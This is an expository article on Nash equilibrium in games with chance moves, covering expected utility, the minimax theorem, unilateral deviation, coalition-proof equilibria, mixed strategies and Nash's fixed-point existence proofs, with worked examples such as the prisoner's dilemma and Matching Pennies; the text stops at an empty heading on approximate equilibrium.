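# Nash equilibrium and unilateral deviation in games with chance moves

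## Strategic games, payoffs and expected utility

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The mathematician John Nash introduced the idea in 1950, while he was a graduate student at Princeton. It is now the standard way of solving a game, which means identifying the combinations of strategies that could last. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on what the others do. Its name comes from early work on gambling and games such as chess. Nachbar (2023), in *Game Theory Basics I*, lists many of the social sciences, computer science and evolutionary biology among the fields that now use it.

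In many games, the result depends partly on dice or cards. A player who has to choose before the roll may know how likely each result is but not which one will occur, so game theorists evaluate each choice by its average payoff, weighting each result by its probability. They also use averages in games without dice or cards, because players can choose at random. Whether averaging makes sense depends on what the payoff numbers represent.

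### Players, strategies and payoffs

A strategic game consists of a set of players and, for each player, a set of strategies and a payoff function. A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player, and each payoff function assigns a number to every profile. A player's payoff can therefore depend on everyone's choices, which Osborne, in *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium*, treats as the essential feature of the definition. The definition does not restrict what the strategies can be. Economists and biologists have applied it to tariff wars, elections and, in Osborne's list, the mating habits of hermaphroditic fish.

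For two players with a few strategies each, a table holds the entire game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **B** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 chooses a row, T or B. Player 2 chooses a column, L or R, without knowing player 1's choice. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's, so if player 1 chooses B and player 2 chooses L, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 0. Comparing the first numbers within a column shows what player 1 could gain by switching. For example, against L, T yields 2 and B yields 3. Comparing the second numbers within a row shows what player 2 could gain.

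This game is the prisoner's dilemma. According to Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran an experiment with a game of this type at the RAND Corporation in January 1950. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, saw the payoffs on a blackboard there and made up a story to fit them. Two suspects sit in separate cells, and each can stay quiet (T or L) or inform on the other (B or R). If both stay quiet, each serves one year. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other serves four years. If both inform, each serves three. Osborne's table gives freedom a payoff of 3, one year 2, three years 1 and four years 0.

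A payoff table can represent games with many moves, such as chess or poker, if each strategy is a complete plan for playing the game. The French mathematician Émile Borel wrote in 1921 that a method of play should mean "a code that determines for every possible circumstance" what the person does. For example, someone who will see a die roll and then either bet or pass has 64 strategies, because a complete plan specifies one of two actions for each of the six faces, and 2⁶ = 64.

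Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, credits the mathematician John von Neumann with recognizing that even a game with many moves can be represented by a table, though the table may be enormous. A plan can include a reaction to anything the player might later observe, so a player loses nothing by choosing one before the game begins. Because nobody has observed anything at that point, the players choose their plans independently of one another.

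### Expected payoffs

Suppose a strategy earns a prize of 12 if a fair die shows a six, and nothing otherwise. Its expected payoff is the average over the six faces, each weighted by its probability:

1/6 × 12 + 5/6 × 0 = 2.

Over a long run of rolls, the average winnings per roll settle near 2, even though no single roll pays 2. In general, if outcomes a₁, …, aₖ have probabilities p₁, …, pₖ and a player's payoff function is u, the expected payoff is p₁u(a₁) + … + pₖu(aₖ).

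The same sum gives expected payoffs when players randomise. A pure strategy is a single definite plan, and a mixed strategy assigns a fixed probability to each pure strategy. If player 1 in the table above plays T with probability 1/4, and player 2 independently plays L with probability 1/3, multiplying gives the probability of each cell: 1/12 for (T, L), 2/12 for (T, R), 3/12 for (B, L) and 6/12 for (B, R). Player 1's expected payoff is (1 × 2 + 2 × 0 + 3 × 3 + 6 × 1)/12 = 17/12, or about 1.42.

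Calculating the expected payoff is easier than explaining why a player should care about it. If the prize is 12 dollars, one sensible person might prefer 2 dollars for certain to the roll of the die, and another might prefer the roll. Appealing to long-run averages doesn't help much if the game is played only once.

### Why payoffs must be utilities

The problem is more serious when the payoffs only rank outcomes, as the prison numbers have done so far. Any other numbers in the same order would represent the ranking equally well, but changing the numbers can change which average is higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives an example in which one pair of prospects has values 2 and 4 and another has values 0 and 5. At even odds, the first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps all four prospects in the same order, but the second pair then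 averages 5, more than the first.

In *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, Osborne (2004) makes the same point with the prisoner's dilemma. Changing every 3 in the table to a 4 and every 2 to a 3 doesn't affect how either suspect ranks the four cells. In the original table, player 1 is indifferent between one year in prison for certain (payoff 2) and a coin toss between freedom and three years (½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2). In the altered table, the certain year has payoff 3 and the coin toss has an expected payoff of only 2.5. The two tables describe suspects with different attitudes to gambles, and knowing how a suspect ranks the sentences isn't enough to determine which table is right.

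The remedy is to include preferences among gambles in the description of the player. Frank Ramsey had the idea in 1926, and von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed it in their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* of 1944. Suppose the worst outcome, four years, has a payoff of 0 and the best, freedom, has a payoff of 3. If a suspect finds three years for certain exactly as good as a one-in-three chance of freedom, with four years otherwise, three years gets a payoff of 1/3 × 3 = 1. If one year for certain is as good as a two-in-three chance of freedom, one year gets a payoff of 2. The payoffs in the table now reflect the suspect's attitude to risk, and ranking gambles by their average payoff reproduces the suspect's choices, at least among the gambles used to set the scale.

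The player's preferences must be consistent in certain ways for the averages to match them on every other gamble too. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found sufficient conditions for this. The usual modern version has four conditions on preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is any list of outcomes with their probabilities.

Two of them are about ordering. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, a player prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that a player who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The third condition, continuity, means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. It rules out an outcome so terrible that no chance of it, however tiny, is worth taking. Some people at first reject this because they would never stake their life for ten dollars, but the Encyclopedia entry points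 out that the same people will accept the small risk of death in crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

Independence, the fourth condition, does most of the work. Suppose a player prefers A to B, and take any third prize C. Now roll a die. In the first game the player gets A on a six and C on anything else; in the second, B on a six and C on anything else. Under independence the player prefers the first game, whatever C may be. It's easy to see that averaging requires this, because

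1/6 u(A) + 5/6 u(C) > 1/6 u(B) + 5/6 u(C)

holds exactly when u(A) > u(B). The C terms cancel.

The main argument for independence is that the outcomes of a lottery exclude one another. A left shoe is worth more to somebody who also has the right one, but nobody receives both A and C from the same roll, so C cannot make A better or worse. Critics answer that what a person might have won can affect how they feel about what they got. Maurice Allais's lotteries of 1953 are the best-known case in which many people's choices violate independence.

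Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed the independence condition without ever stating it, as Fishburn and Wakker show in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern mixed classes of equally good lotteries rather than individual lotteries, which makes sense only if replacing a lottery with an equally good one never affects the value of a mixture. This requirement is a form of independence. The economist Jacob Marschak and Nash published the first explicit statements of the condition in 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*. Fishburn and Wakker conclude that decision methods based on expected utility are justified only if independence is.

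By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a player's preferences among lotteries satisfy the four conditions if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the player always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u. This function, called a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. If u works, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, just as the same temperatures can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Squaring nonnegative utilities or taking their square roots keeps the order of outcomes but can change the order of lotteries.

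This definition of payoffs resolves the puzzle about the die. A player whose payoff is 12 on a six and 0 otherwise is by definition indifferent between the roll and a certain payoff of 2. A player who would win 12 dollars on a six may not be indifferent between the roll and a certain 2 dollars. Nachbar warns that setting payoffs equal to money excludes envy, altruism and dislike of risk, all of which the theory allows. The definition also implies that players maximise expected payoff, without a further assumption about behaviour, so anyone who thinks they would choose differently has to change the payoffs. This makes the theory flexible but harder to test, because an experimenter can control the dollars but can't observe the utilities.

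Payoffs also cannot be compared across people. A payoff of 2 for player 1 and a payoff of 2 for player 2 are on separate scales, and the theorem does not relate those scales.

### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

A zero-sum game is a two-player game in which the two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Since each player's scale is arbitrary, the strict requirement is only that the payoffs add up to zero under some choice of scales. The prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum because both suspects do better at (T, L) than at (B, R).

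In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If player 1 always shows heads, an opponent who notices can win every time by showing tails. If player 1 instead shows heads with probability p, the expected payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2p against tails. Unless p is ½, one of these is negative. At p = ½ both are zero, so player 1 can guarantee an expected payoff of 0 even against an opponent who knows the probabilities. Player 2 can likewise hold player 1's expected payoff to 0 by showing heads with probability ½.

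Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved that the two guarantees always meet. This is the minimax theorem: every zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies has a number V, the value of the game, such that

max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂) = min over σ₂ of max over σ₁ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂) = V,

where σ₁ and σ₂ range over the players' mixed strategies. The left side is the most that player 1 can secure against an opponent who knows σ₁ and replies as harmfully as possible. The middle expression is the lowest ceiling that player 2 can put on player 1's expected payoff. With pure strategies alone the equality can fail; in Matching Pennies the two sides would be −1 and 1.

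Unpredictability of this sort has practical uses. Submarines make sudden hard turns to detect a vessel trailing them. Nachbar relays a report that a captain of the USS *Lapon* used dice to randomise the turns.

Playing for the best guarantee is much less attractive when the players' interests overlap. In Nachbar's example, two players want to choose the same option, A or B. If both choose A, player 1 gets 8 and player 2 gets 10, with these payoffs reversed if both choose B. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Player 1's safest strategy is to choose A with probability 5/9, which guarantees an expected payoff of 40/9, or about 4.4. But player 2's best reply to that is A, and against A player 1 would get 8 by choosing A with certainty. The safest strategy protects against an opponent trying to minimize player 1's payoff, which player 2 is not trying to do.

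### From Cournot to Nash

Economists had met a problem of overlapping interests long before. In 1838 Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed a duopoly, a market with two sellers, who in this case supplied spring water. In the version that textbooks now use, each firm chooses a quantity, q₁ or q₂, and the price is 1 − q₁ − q₂. With a cost of 0.1 per unit, firm 1's most profitable quantity is (0.9 − q₂)/2, and firm 2's is (0.9 − q₁)/2. Both conditions hold only when each firm produces 0.3, at a price of 0.4. Cournot argued that this state is stable, and that a producer who, in the translation quoted in *Cournot competition*, "leaves it temporarily" will end up back there. (Nachbar adds that it isn't clear exactly which model Cournot had in mind.)

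This is recognisably Nash's reasoning, and some economists speak of a Cournot–Nash equilibrium. Myerson thinks the label is misleading, because Cournot solved particular models and never set out the general method. Later readers also doubted the method, asking why firm 1's manager would treat firm 2's output as fixed if firm 2's best output depends on firm 1's. The answer, which Cournot lacked, is that a strategy is a complete plan. If firm 2 adjusts next year to what firm 1 does this year, the adjustment is already part of firm 2's strategy, and firm 1 takes that strategy, rather than firm 2's output, as fixed.

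Von Neumann had most of the pieces by 1928 but confined himself largely to zero-sum games. Myerson attributes this partly to the problem of utility. Economists at the time regarded utility as only a ranking, so von Neumann avoided the question by treating payoffs as money passing between the players, and such payments sum to zero. The axioms that he and Morgenstern published in 1947 made this treatment unnecessary, but the two still worked largely with zero-sum games. For games with more than two players, they studied coalitions, which are groups of players who coordinate their strategies. Myerson also cites the form of the minimax theorem, an equality between two guarantees that had no obvious extension to three players or to two players whose interests were not opposed.

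Nash started with a strategy for each player and asked whether each was the best that player could do against the others. This question makes sense for any number of players and any payoffs. Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950) defines such an equilibrium point and sketches a proof that every finite game has one, all in about a page. His *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) gives the fuller theory and bases it on "the absence of coalitions", meaning that each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the rest. The theory can still cover negotiation, because Nash proposed treating the steps of a negotiation as moves in a larger game. Holt and Roth report that von Neumann was polite about the new approach but not enthusiastic.

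In two-player zero-sum games, the existence of an equilibrium point is equivalent to the minimax theorem, and each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a given game. Nash noted in the 1950 paper that equilibrium payoffs need not be the same in general. In the game with options A and B, for example, both players choosing A is an equilibrium and so is both choosing B, but the two players prefer different equilibria.

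## Unilateral deviation and Nash equilibrium

Nash's question, whether each player's strategy is the best that player could do against the others, comes down to a subtraction. Write s for a strategy profile, sᵢ for player i's strategy in it, and s₋ᵢ for everybody else's. If player i used some other strategy tᵢ while the rest kept to s₋ᵢ, player i's expected payoff would change by

uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s).

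Replacing sᵢ with tᵢ is a unilateral deviation, and the resulting change in player i's expected payoff is the gain from it, which may be negative. The profile s is a Nash equilibrium if this gain is zero or less for every player i and every available strategy tᵢ. Equivalently, each player's strategy in s is a best response, meaning it has the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies.

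Each gain is the difference between two payoffs to the same player, so the definition doesn't require comparing utilities between players. Changing the zero or the unit of a player's utility scale also doesn't affect which gains are positive.

### Testing the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, T and L mean staying quiet, and B and R mean informing. Each player has one alternative in each cell, so there are eight gains to compute:

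| Profile | Player 1's gain from switching | Player 2's gain from switching |
|---|---|---|
| (T, L) | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| (T, R) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| (B, L) | 2 − 3 = −1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| (B, R) | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

A profile is not a Nash equilibrium if even one player's gain from deviating alone is positive. At (T, R), player 2 is as well off as possible, but player 1 would gain by informing, so the profile is not an equilibrium. Only (B, R), where both suspects inform, is an equilibrium. Informing gives each suspect a payoff exactly 1 higher than staying quiet, whatever the other does, so it strictly dominates staying quiet. A strictly dominated strategy is never a best response, so it can't be part of any equilibrium.

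A deviation in this sense is a comparison between two profiles, not a move that the other players then answer. In Nash's 1951 definition, each player maximises their payoff with the others' strategies "held fixed". People new to the prisoner's dilemma often make a different comparison. They may compare (T, L) with (B, R), which changes both strategies at once, because they expect two suspects in the same position to reason the same way. Or they may worry that informing will provoke the partner to inform, although the partner is in another cell and can't see the choice.

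If a player can see the other's choice and react to it, that player's whole plan stays fixed when the other deviates, as with Cournot's firms. Suppose player 2 learns player 1's choice before choosing and plans to copy it. Player 1's best response is then to stay quiet, which gives 2, whereas informing gives 1. These two strategies still aren't an equilibrium, because player 2 would gain 1 by switching to a plan of informing whatever player 1 does. Player 1's best response to that plan is to inform, which leaves both suspects with 1 again.

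A positive gain also doesn't show which outcome will come next. At (T, L), each suspect would gain 1 by switching alone, but each would lose 1 if both switched.

### Strict and weak equilibria

At (B, R) either suspect would lose by switching. An equilibrium is strict if every unilateral deviation makes the deviating player worse off. It is weak if some deviation leaves that player's payoff exactly the same, which the definition allows because it excludes only positive gains. The sixth example in Nash's 1951 paper has one equilibrium of each kind:

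| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The profile (a, α) is a strict equilibrium, since a player who deviates alone drops from 1 to 0. The profile (b, β) is also an equilibrium, but not a strict one, since both players get 0 there and a player who deviates alone still gets 0. Nash called (b, β) "an example of instability".

If player 1 thinks there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that player 2 will choose α, then a has an expected payoff of 0.01 and b still has 0. Strategy a weakly dominates b because it does at least as well against every strategy of player 2 and better against at least one. Weakly dominated strategies, unlike strictly dominated ones, can appear in an equilibrium. An analyst who finds these strategies implausible can discard the equilibria that use them and still have at least one left, because, as Osborne notes, every finite game has an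 equilibrium in which no player uses a weakly dominated strategy.

Discarding all weak equilibria would be too restrictive. The only equilibrium of Matching Pennies is weak, and neither player's strategy in it is weakly dominated.

### Joint deviations

The equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, (B, R), is strict, yet each suspect would gain 1 if both changed to (T, L). Osborne observes that the suspects would like to get to (T, L) but that their individual incentives lead to (B, R). A joint change is not a unilateral deviation, so it does not affect whether (B, R) is a Nash equilibrium.

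The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced a more demanding definition, strong equilibrium, in his 1959 paper *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games*. A profile is a strong equilibrium if no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together while everyone else's strategies stay the same. A group may have only one member, so every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. A group may also include everybody, so no other profile can be better for all the players. The prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because both players would gain by leaving its only Nash equilibrium together.

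Aumann was thinking about repeated play, where players have more to hold them to an agreement than two suspects who choose once. His 1959 theorem relates the payoffs acceptable in a single play to average payoffs at strong equilibria of the repeated game, according to the abstract of its sequel, *Acceptable points in games of perfect information* (1960).

Strong equilibrium seems too demanding for a game played once. If the suspects could talk beforehand and agreed to stay quiet, each would gain by breaking the agreement, so it's odd to treat it as a threat to (B, R). Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, consider players who can discuss their strategies freely but can't make binding commitments. An agreement among such players must be a Nash equilibrium to survive, but that isn't enough, because a group may be able to arrange a deviation that its members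 would carry out.

The definition of a coalition-proof equilibrium starts with single players and builds up to larger groups. Any deviation by a single player is self-enforcing, because there is no smaller group within it that could deviate further. A deviation by a larger group is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it has a further self-enforcing deviation that benefits all of the smaller group's members. A profile is coalition-proof if no group has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members. (B, R) is coalition-proof. The joint move to (T, L) benefits both suspects, but it is not self-enforcing because either of them would then gain by informing.

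Coalition-proof equilibria don't always exist. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, give a three-player version of Matching Pennies. If all three coins match, players 1 and 2 each win 1 and player 3 loses 2. Otherwise players 1 and 2 each lose 1 and player 3 wins 2. In one Nash equilibrium, players 1 and 2 show heads and player 3 shows tails. Neither player 1 nor player 2 can gain by switching alone, because the three coins still wouldn't match. But if both switch to tails, all three coins match, and players 1 and 2 each go from −1 to 1. Neither then has a reason to back out, because 1 is the most either can get.

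The mirror-image equilibrium fails in the same way. In another equilibrium, all three players toss their coins. A match then has probability 1/4, so players 1 and 2 each have an expected payoff of 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2. If these two agree to show heads, the probability of a match rises to 1/2 and their expected payoff to 0, and neither can then gain by switching alone. The game has no other Nash equilibria, so it has no coalition-proof equilibrium.

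Nash equilibrium is a weaker requirement, and every finite game has one. This is only true if the players can use mixed strategies.

### Mixed strategies in Matching Pennies

In the two-player version of Matching Pennies, player 1 wins if the coins match and player 2 wins if they differ. No cell of the table is a Nash equilibrium, because the loser could have won by showing the other side, a gain of 2. These switches form a cycle. If both coins show heads, player 2 would switch to tails, then player 1 to tails, then player 2 to heads, and then player 1 back to heads.

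The definition of equilibrium stays the same with mixed strategies, except that sᵢ and tᵢ can now be mixtures. Let p be the probability that player 1 shows heads, and q the probability that player 2 does. Player 1 expects 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. If q is greater than ½, heads is the only best response, and if q is less than ½, tails is. If q is exactly ½, heads, tails and every mixture of them yield 0, so all of player 1's strategies are best responses. Player 2 wants the coins to differ, so player 2's only best response is tails if p is greater than ½ and heads if p is less than ½.

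If an equilibrium had q greater than ½, player 1 would have to show heads for certain. Player 2's only best response would then be tails, which makes q equal to 0, a contradiction. If q were less than ½, player 1 would show tails and player 2 would respond with heads, making q equal to 1, also a contradiction. So q is ½, and the same reasoning about player 2 gives p = ½. Neither player can gain by deviating from (½, ½), so it is the game's only equilibrium. The calculation uses only the probabilities and does not address whether real players toss coins.

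Allowing mixed strategies never destroys an equilibrium in pure strategies, but it can add others. The game with options A and B, where a match pays one player 8 and the other 10, has a third equilibrium besides the two pure ones. In it, player 1 chooses A with probability 4/9 and player 2 chooses A with probability 5/9. Player 1 then expects 8 × 5/9 = 40/9 from A and 10 × 4/9 = 40/9 from B, and player 2 also expects 40/9 from either option. The players fail to match slightly more than half the time (41 times in 81), and each expects about 4.4, compared with at least 8 in either pure equilibrium.

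### Checking a mixed equilibrium

A player has infinitely many mixed strategies, so checking every deviation directly would be impossible. Nash found two ways around this, both of which follow from the formula for the expected payoff. Write σ for a profile of mixed strategies and σᵢ(a) for the probability that player i's mixture gives to the pure strategy a. Then

uᵢ(σ) = Σₐ σᵢ(a) · uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ).

A player's expected payoff is the average of what each pure strategy would earn against the others' mixtures, weighted by the player's own probabilities. It is linear in those probabilities, so in a game with two strategies, the graph of player 1's expected payoff against p is a straight line.

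A mixed strategy's expected payoff is an average of the expected payoffs of its pure strategies, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. If no pure strategy gives player i a higher expected payoff than σᵢ, no mixture does either, so it's enough to check the pure deviations. With two players and three pure strategies each, that takes six comparisons.

Because the payoff to a mixed strategy σᵢ is a weighted average of the payoffs to its pure strategies, every pure strategy that a player uses in equilibrium must be a best response to the other players' strategies. If σᵢ gave positive probability to a pure strategy that earned less than the best available one, moving that probability to the best one would raise the average. All the pure strategies in a player's equilibrium mixture therefore earn the same amount, and the unused ones earn no more than that. This is called the indifference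 condition, and any profile that satisfies it for every player is an equilibrium.

Osborne illustrates the check with a table that is missing several payoffs:

| | C (1/3) | R (2/3) | L (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T (3/4)** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | ·, 2 |
| **B (1/4)** | 5, 1 | 0, 7 | ·, 4 |
| **M (0)** | 0, · | 2, · | ·, · |

The probabilities in brackets are the proposed mixtures. Against player 2's mixture, T earns player 1 an expected 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/3, B also earns 5/3, and M earns 4/3. Player 1 uses T and B but not M, as the condition requires. For player 2, all three columns earn 5/2. The condition allows player 2 to leave out L even though it does as well as the other two. The missing payoffs could be anything, because they belong either to cells with probability zero or to deviations by two players at once.

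A mixed strategy can also strictly dominate a strategy that no pure strategy dominates. In another of Osborne's examples, player 1's strategy T gives a payoff of 1 in both columns, M gives 4 in the left column and 0 in the right, and B gives 0 and 3. Neither M nor B is better than T in both columns, but an even mixture of M and B gives an expected payoff of 2 in the left column and 1.5 in the right. T is therefore strictly dominated and can be ignored when searching for equilibria.

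The indifference condition implies that an equilibrium in which a player mixes two or more pure strategies is never strict, since that player could switch to any of them and lose nothing. It also makes each player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs. Suppose player 1's payoff from a match on heads in Matching Pennies rises from 1 to 3, with player 2's payoffs unchanged. In equilibrium, player 1 still shows heads half the time despite the higher payoff, because that keeps player 2 indifferent. Player 2's probability of heads, q, falls from 1/2 to 1/3, where player 1's expected payoffs from heads (4q − 1) and tails (1 − 2q) are equal.

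The equality is only a condition that the probabilities must satisfy for no player to have a reason to change. Osborne warns that the theory doesn't imply that players choose their probabilities in order to keep their opponents indifferent.

### Why every finite game has an equilibrium

A finite game has finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies. Nash proved that every such game has at least one equilibrium, in pure or mixed strategies. His 1950 proof maps each strategy profile to the set of profiles made up of best responses to it, then shows that some profile belongs to its own set and is therefore an equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, player 1's best response jumps from tails to heads as q, the probability that player 2 plays heads, rises past ½, and at exactly ½ player 1 has infinitely many best responses. Because best responses can behave this way, Nash used Kakutani's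 fixed-point theorem, which applies to maps that assign a set to each point.

The 1951 proof is simpler because it uses a map that adjusts strategies gradually. Start from any profile σ. For each player i and pure strategy a, work out the gain from switching to a, and count it as zero if it is negative:

gᵢ(a) = max(0, uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)).

Then add each gain to the probability of the strategy it belongs to, and divide by the new total so that the probabilities add up to 1 again:

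new σᵢ(a) = (σᵢ(a) + gᵢ(a)) / (1 + Σ_b gᵢ(b)).

Every player's mixture changes in this way at the same time, based on the old profile. This shifts weight towards the pure strategies that would have been profitable deviations.

Take Matching Pennies with both players showing heads with probability 0.75. The coins match with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so player 1, the matcher, expects 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25, and player 2 expects −0.25. Against player 2's mixture, heads would earn player 1 an expected 0.5, a gain of 0.25, and tails would earn −0.5, which counts as no gain. Player 1's new probability of heads is

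(0.75 + 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

Player 2 would earn 0.5 from tails, a gain of 0.75, and nothing extra from heads. So player 2's probability of heads falls to

0.75 / (1 + 0.75) = 3/7,

or about 0.43. If both players start at one half instead, every pure strategy earns 0, all the gains are zero and nothing moves.

The rest of the proof must show that in every finite game the map leaves some profile unchanged, and that any such profile is an equilibrium.

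#### Brouwer's theorem

The existence of a fixed point comes from a theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer published in 1911. Every continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself leaves at least one point fixed. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. On the interval from 0 to 1, the map can't send 0 any lower or 1 any higher, so its graph starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. Because the map is continuous, the graph has no breaks and must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the map leaves that point unchanged.

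As Cai (2014) points out in *COMP 553*, all the conditions are necessary. Turning a ring by 90 degrees moves every point, which is possible because the ring has a hole and so isn't convex. Halving every number greater than 0 and up to 1 also moves every point, because the set leaves out 0. Adding 1 moves every point on the entire number line, which is unbounded. On the numbers from 0 to 1, a map with a jump can move every point by sending numbers up to ½ to 1 and larger numbers to 0.

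Nash's map meets the conditions of Brouwer's theorem, so it has a fixed point. In Matching Pennies, a mixed profile is a pair of probabilities (p, q), so the profiles form a square, including its sides. In larger games, they form a higher-dimensional set that is also closed, bounded and convex. The map sends every mixed profile to a mixed profile, and it is continuous because it uses only sums, products, a maximum and division by a number that is never less than 1.

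Brouwer's theorem is harder to prove in higher dimensions, but the core of a proof can be a finite counting argument. *A Tutorial on the Proof of the Existence of Nash Equilibria* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown) uses one such argument, Sperner's lemma. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (Lyu and Li, 2026) starts from a related theorem by the economist Herbert Scarf and proves Nash's theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

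The proof starts with the set of points whose coordinates are nonnegative and add up to 1, like the probabilities in a mixed strategy. A map from this set to itself can't lower all the coordinates of a point, because their sum stays the same. So each point on a fine grid can be labeled with the number of a coordinate that the map does not lower. By Scarf's theorem, there is always a cluster of nearby grid points in which each coordinate either has its number as the label of some point or is close to zero at every point.

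The proof of Scarf's theorem works like a walk through a building with finitely many rooms. One door of a certain kind leads in from outside. Any room with such doors has exactly two, except the target rooms, which have one. A visitor who comes in from outside and always leaves a room by the other such door never enters the same room twice, so the walk must end in a target room. The target rooms correspond to the clusters.

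As the grid gets finer, the clusters shrink, and some sequence of them converges to a single point. By continuity, the map lowers none of the coordinates that served as labels at this point. The other coordinates are zero there, so the labelled ones already add up to 1 and none of them can rise, which means the point is fixed. Lyu and Li then extend the result from one such set to a combination of several, one for each player.

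#### Fixed points are equilibria

Suppose the map leaves a profile σ unchanged, and consider any player i. Of the pure strategies that player i uses, at least one earns no more than σᵢ as a whole, since the terms of an average can't all be above it. Call this strategy a. Its gain gᵢ(a) is zero, so the map turns its probability from σᵢ(a) into

σᵢ(a) / (1 + Σ_b gᵢ(b)).

But the probability is positive and hasn't changed, so the denominator must be 1, and all of player i's gains are zero. Player i therefore has no profitable pure deviation, and hence no profitable mixed deviation. This holds for every player, so σ is an equilibrium. Conversely, in an equilibrium all the gains are zero, so the map changes nothing.

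#### Repeating the map

The proof shows that an equilibrium exists but doesn't give a way to find it. Applying the map repeatedly is an obvious method to try, and it works in the prisoner's dilemma. If both suspects start by staying quiet, the probability that each informs goes from 0 to 1/2, then 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on towards 1.

It doesn't work in Matching Pennies. If the players start very near the equilibrium, with player 1 showing heads with probability 0.55 and player 2 with probability 0.5, then after two applications player 1 is at exactly 0.5, but player 2 has moved to 5/12, or about 0.417. They are now further from the equilibrium than when they started, and close to the equilibrium each further application multiplies the distance by roughly 1.4.

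In *Dynamics of the Nash Map*, Becker, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2007) studied repeated applications of the Nash map in games with two players and two strategies each. They found exactly three types of behaviour, with the prisoner's dilemma, Matching Pennies and Chicken as examples. *The dynamics of 2 by 2 games*, a later summary of this work by Kitchens (2008), describes the behaviour as trivial if there is a dominant strategy, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

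Nash also used the map to show that a game whose players have interchangeable positions always has an equilibrium in which they all use the same mixture. If they all start with the same mixture, the map moves them all to the same new one, so it has a fixed point among the profiles in which everyone uses the same mixture.

Moreno and Wooders describe a game of this sort. Two firms decide whether to enter a market that has room for only one. Each gets −2 if both enter and 0 if neither does. If only one enters, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. In both pure equilibria one firm enters and the other stays out, although the firms are identical. In the symmetric equilibrium each firm enters with probability ½ and has an expected payoff of −½.

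### Where the proof needs finiteness and linearity

With finitely many pure strategies, the set of mixed profiles is closed and bounded, and every player has a best response to anything the others do. Either property can fail in an infinite game. Suppose two players each name a whole number. The player with the higher number gets 1, the other gets 0, and a tie gives each ½. Whatever mixture one player uses, the other can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1 by naming a large enough number, because the mixture rarely produces very large numbers. In an equilibrium, both players would therefore need an expected payoff of 1. But the two payoffs always add to 1, so there is no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies.

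Every finite game has an equilibrium, but some infinite games have one too. Cournot's firms, for example, choose from a continuous range of quantities, and it is an equilibrium for each to produce 0.3.

Linearity matters at two points in the proof. It lets the argument go from pure deviations to mixed ones, and it guarantees that some pure strategy in a player's mixture earns no more than the mixture does. To see what can go wrong, suppose that the players in Matching Pennies dislike randomising. A player who shows heads with probability p pays a cost of 0.4 × p(1 − p), which is zero for a pure strategy and largest, at 0.1, for an even mixture. Payoffs are still continuous, so Nash's map still has a fixed point, and (½, ½) is one. Each player expects −0.1 there. Switching to heads for certain would bring the player's payoff to 0, and so would switching to tails. The map adds 0.1 to both probabilities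 and divides by 1.2, which gives

(0.5 + 0.1) / 1.2 = 0.5.

The profile stays the same even though both players could gain by deviating. This game has no equilibrium. Because mixing has a cost, one of the two pure strategies is better than any mixture, so both players would have to use pure strategies, and Matching Pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies. Expected utility theory rules out such cases by assuming that the payoff from a mixture is the average of the payoffs from its parts. If people's preferences violate the independence condition, the theorem no longer guarantees an equilibrium.

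### Approximate equilibrium

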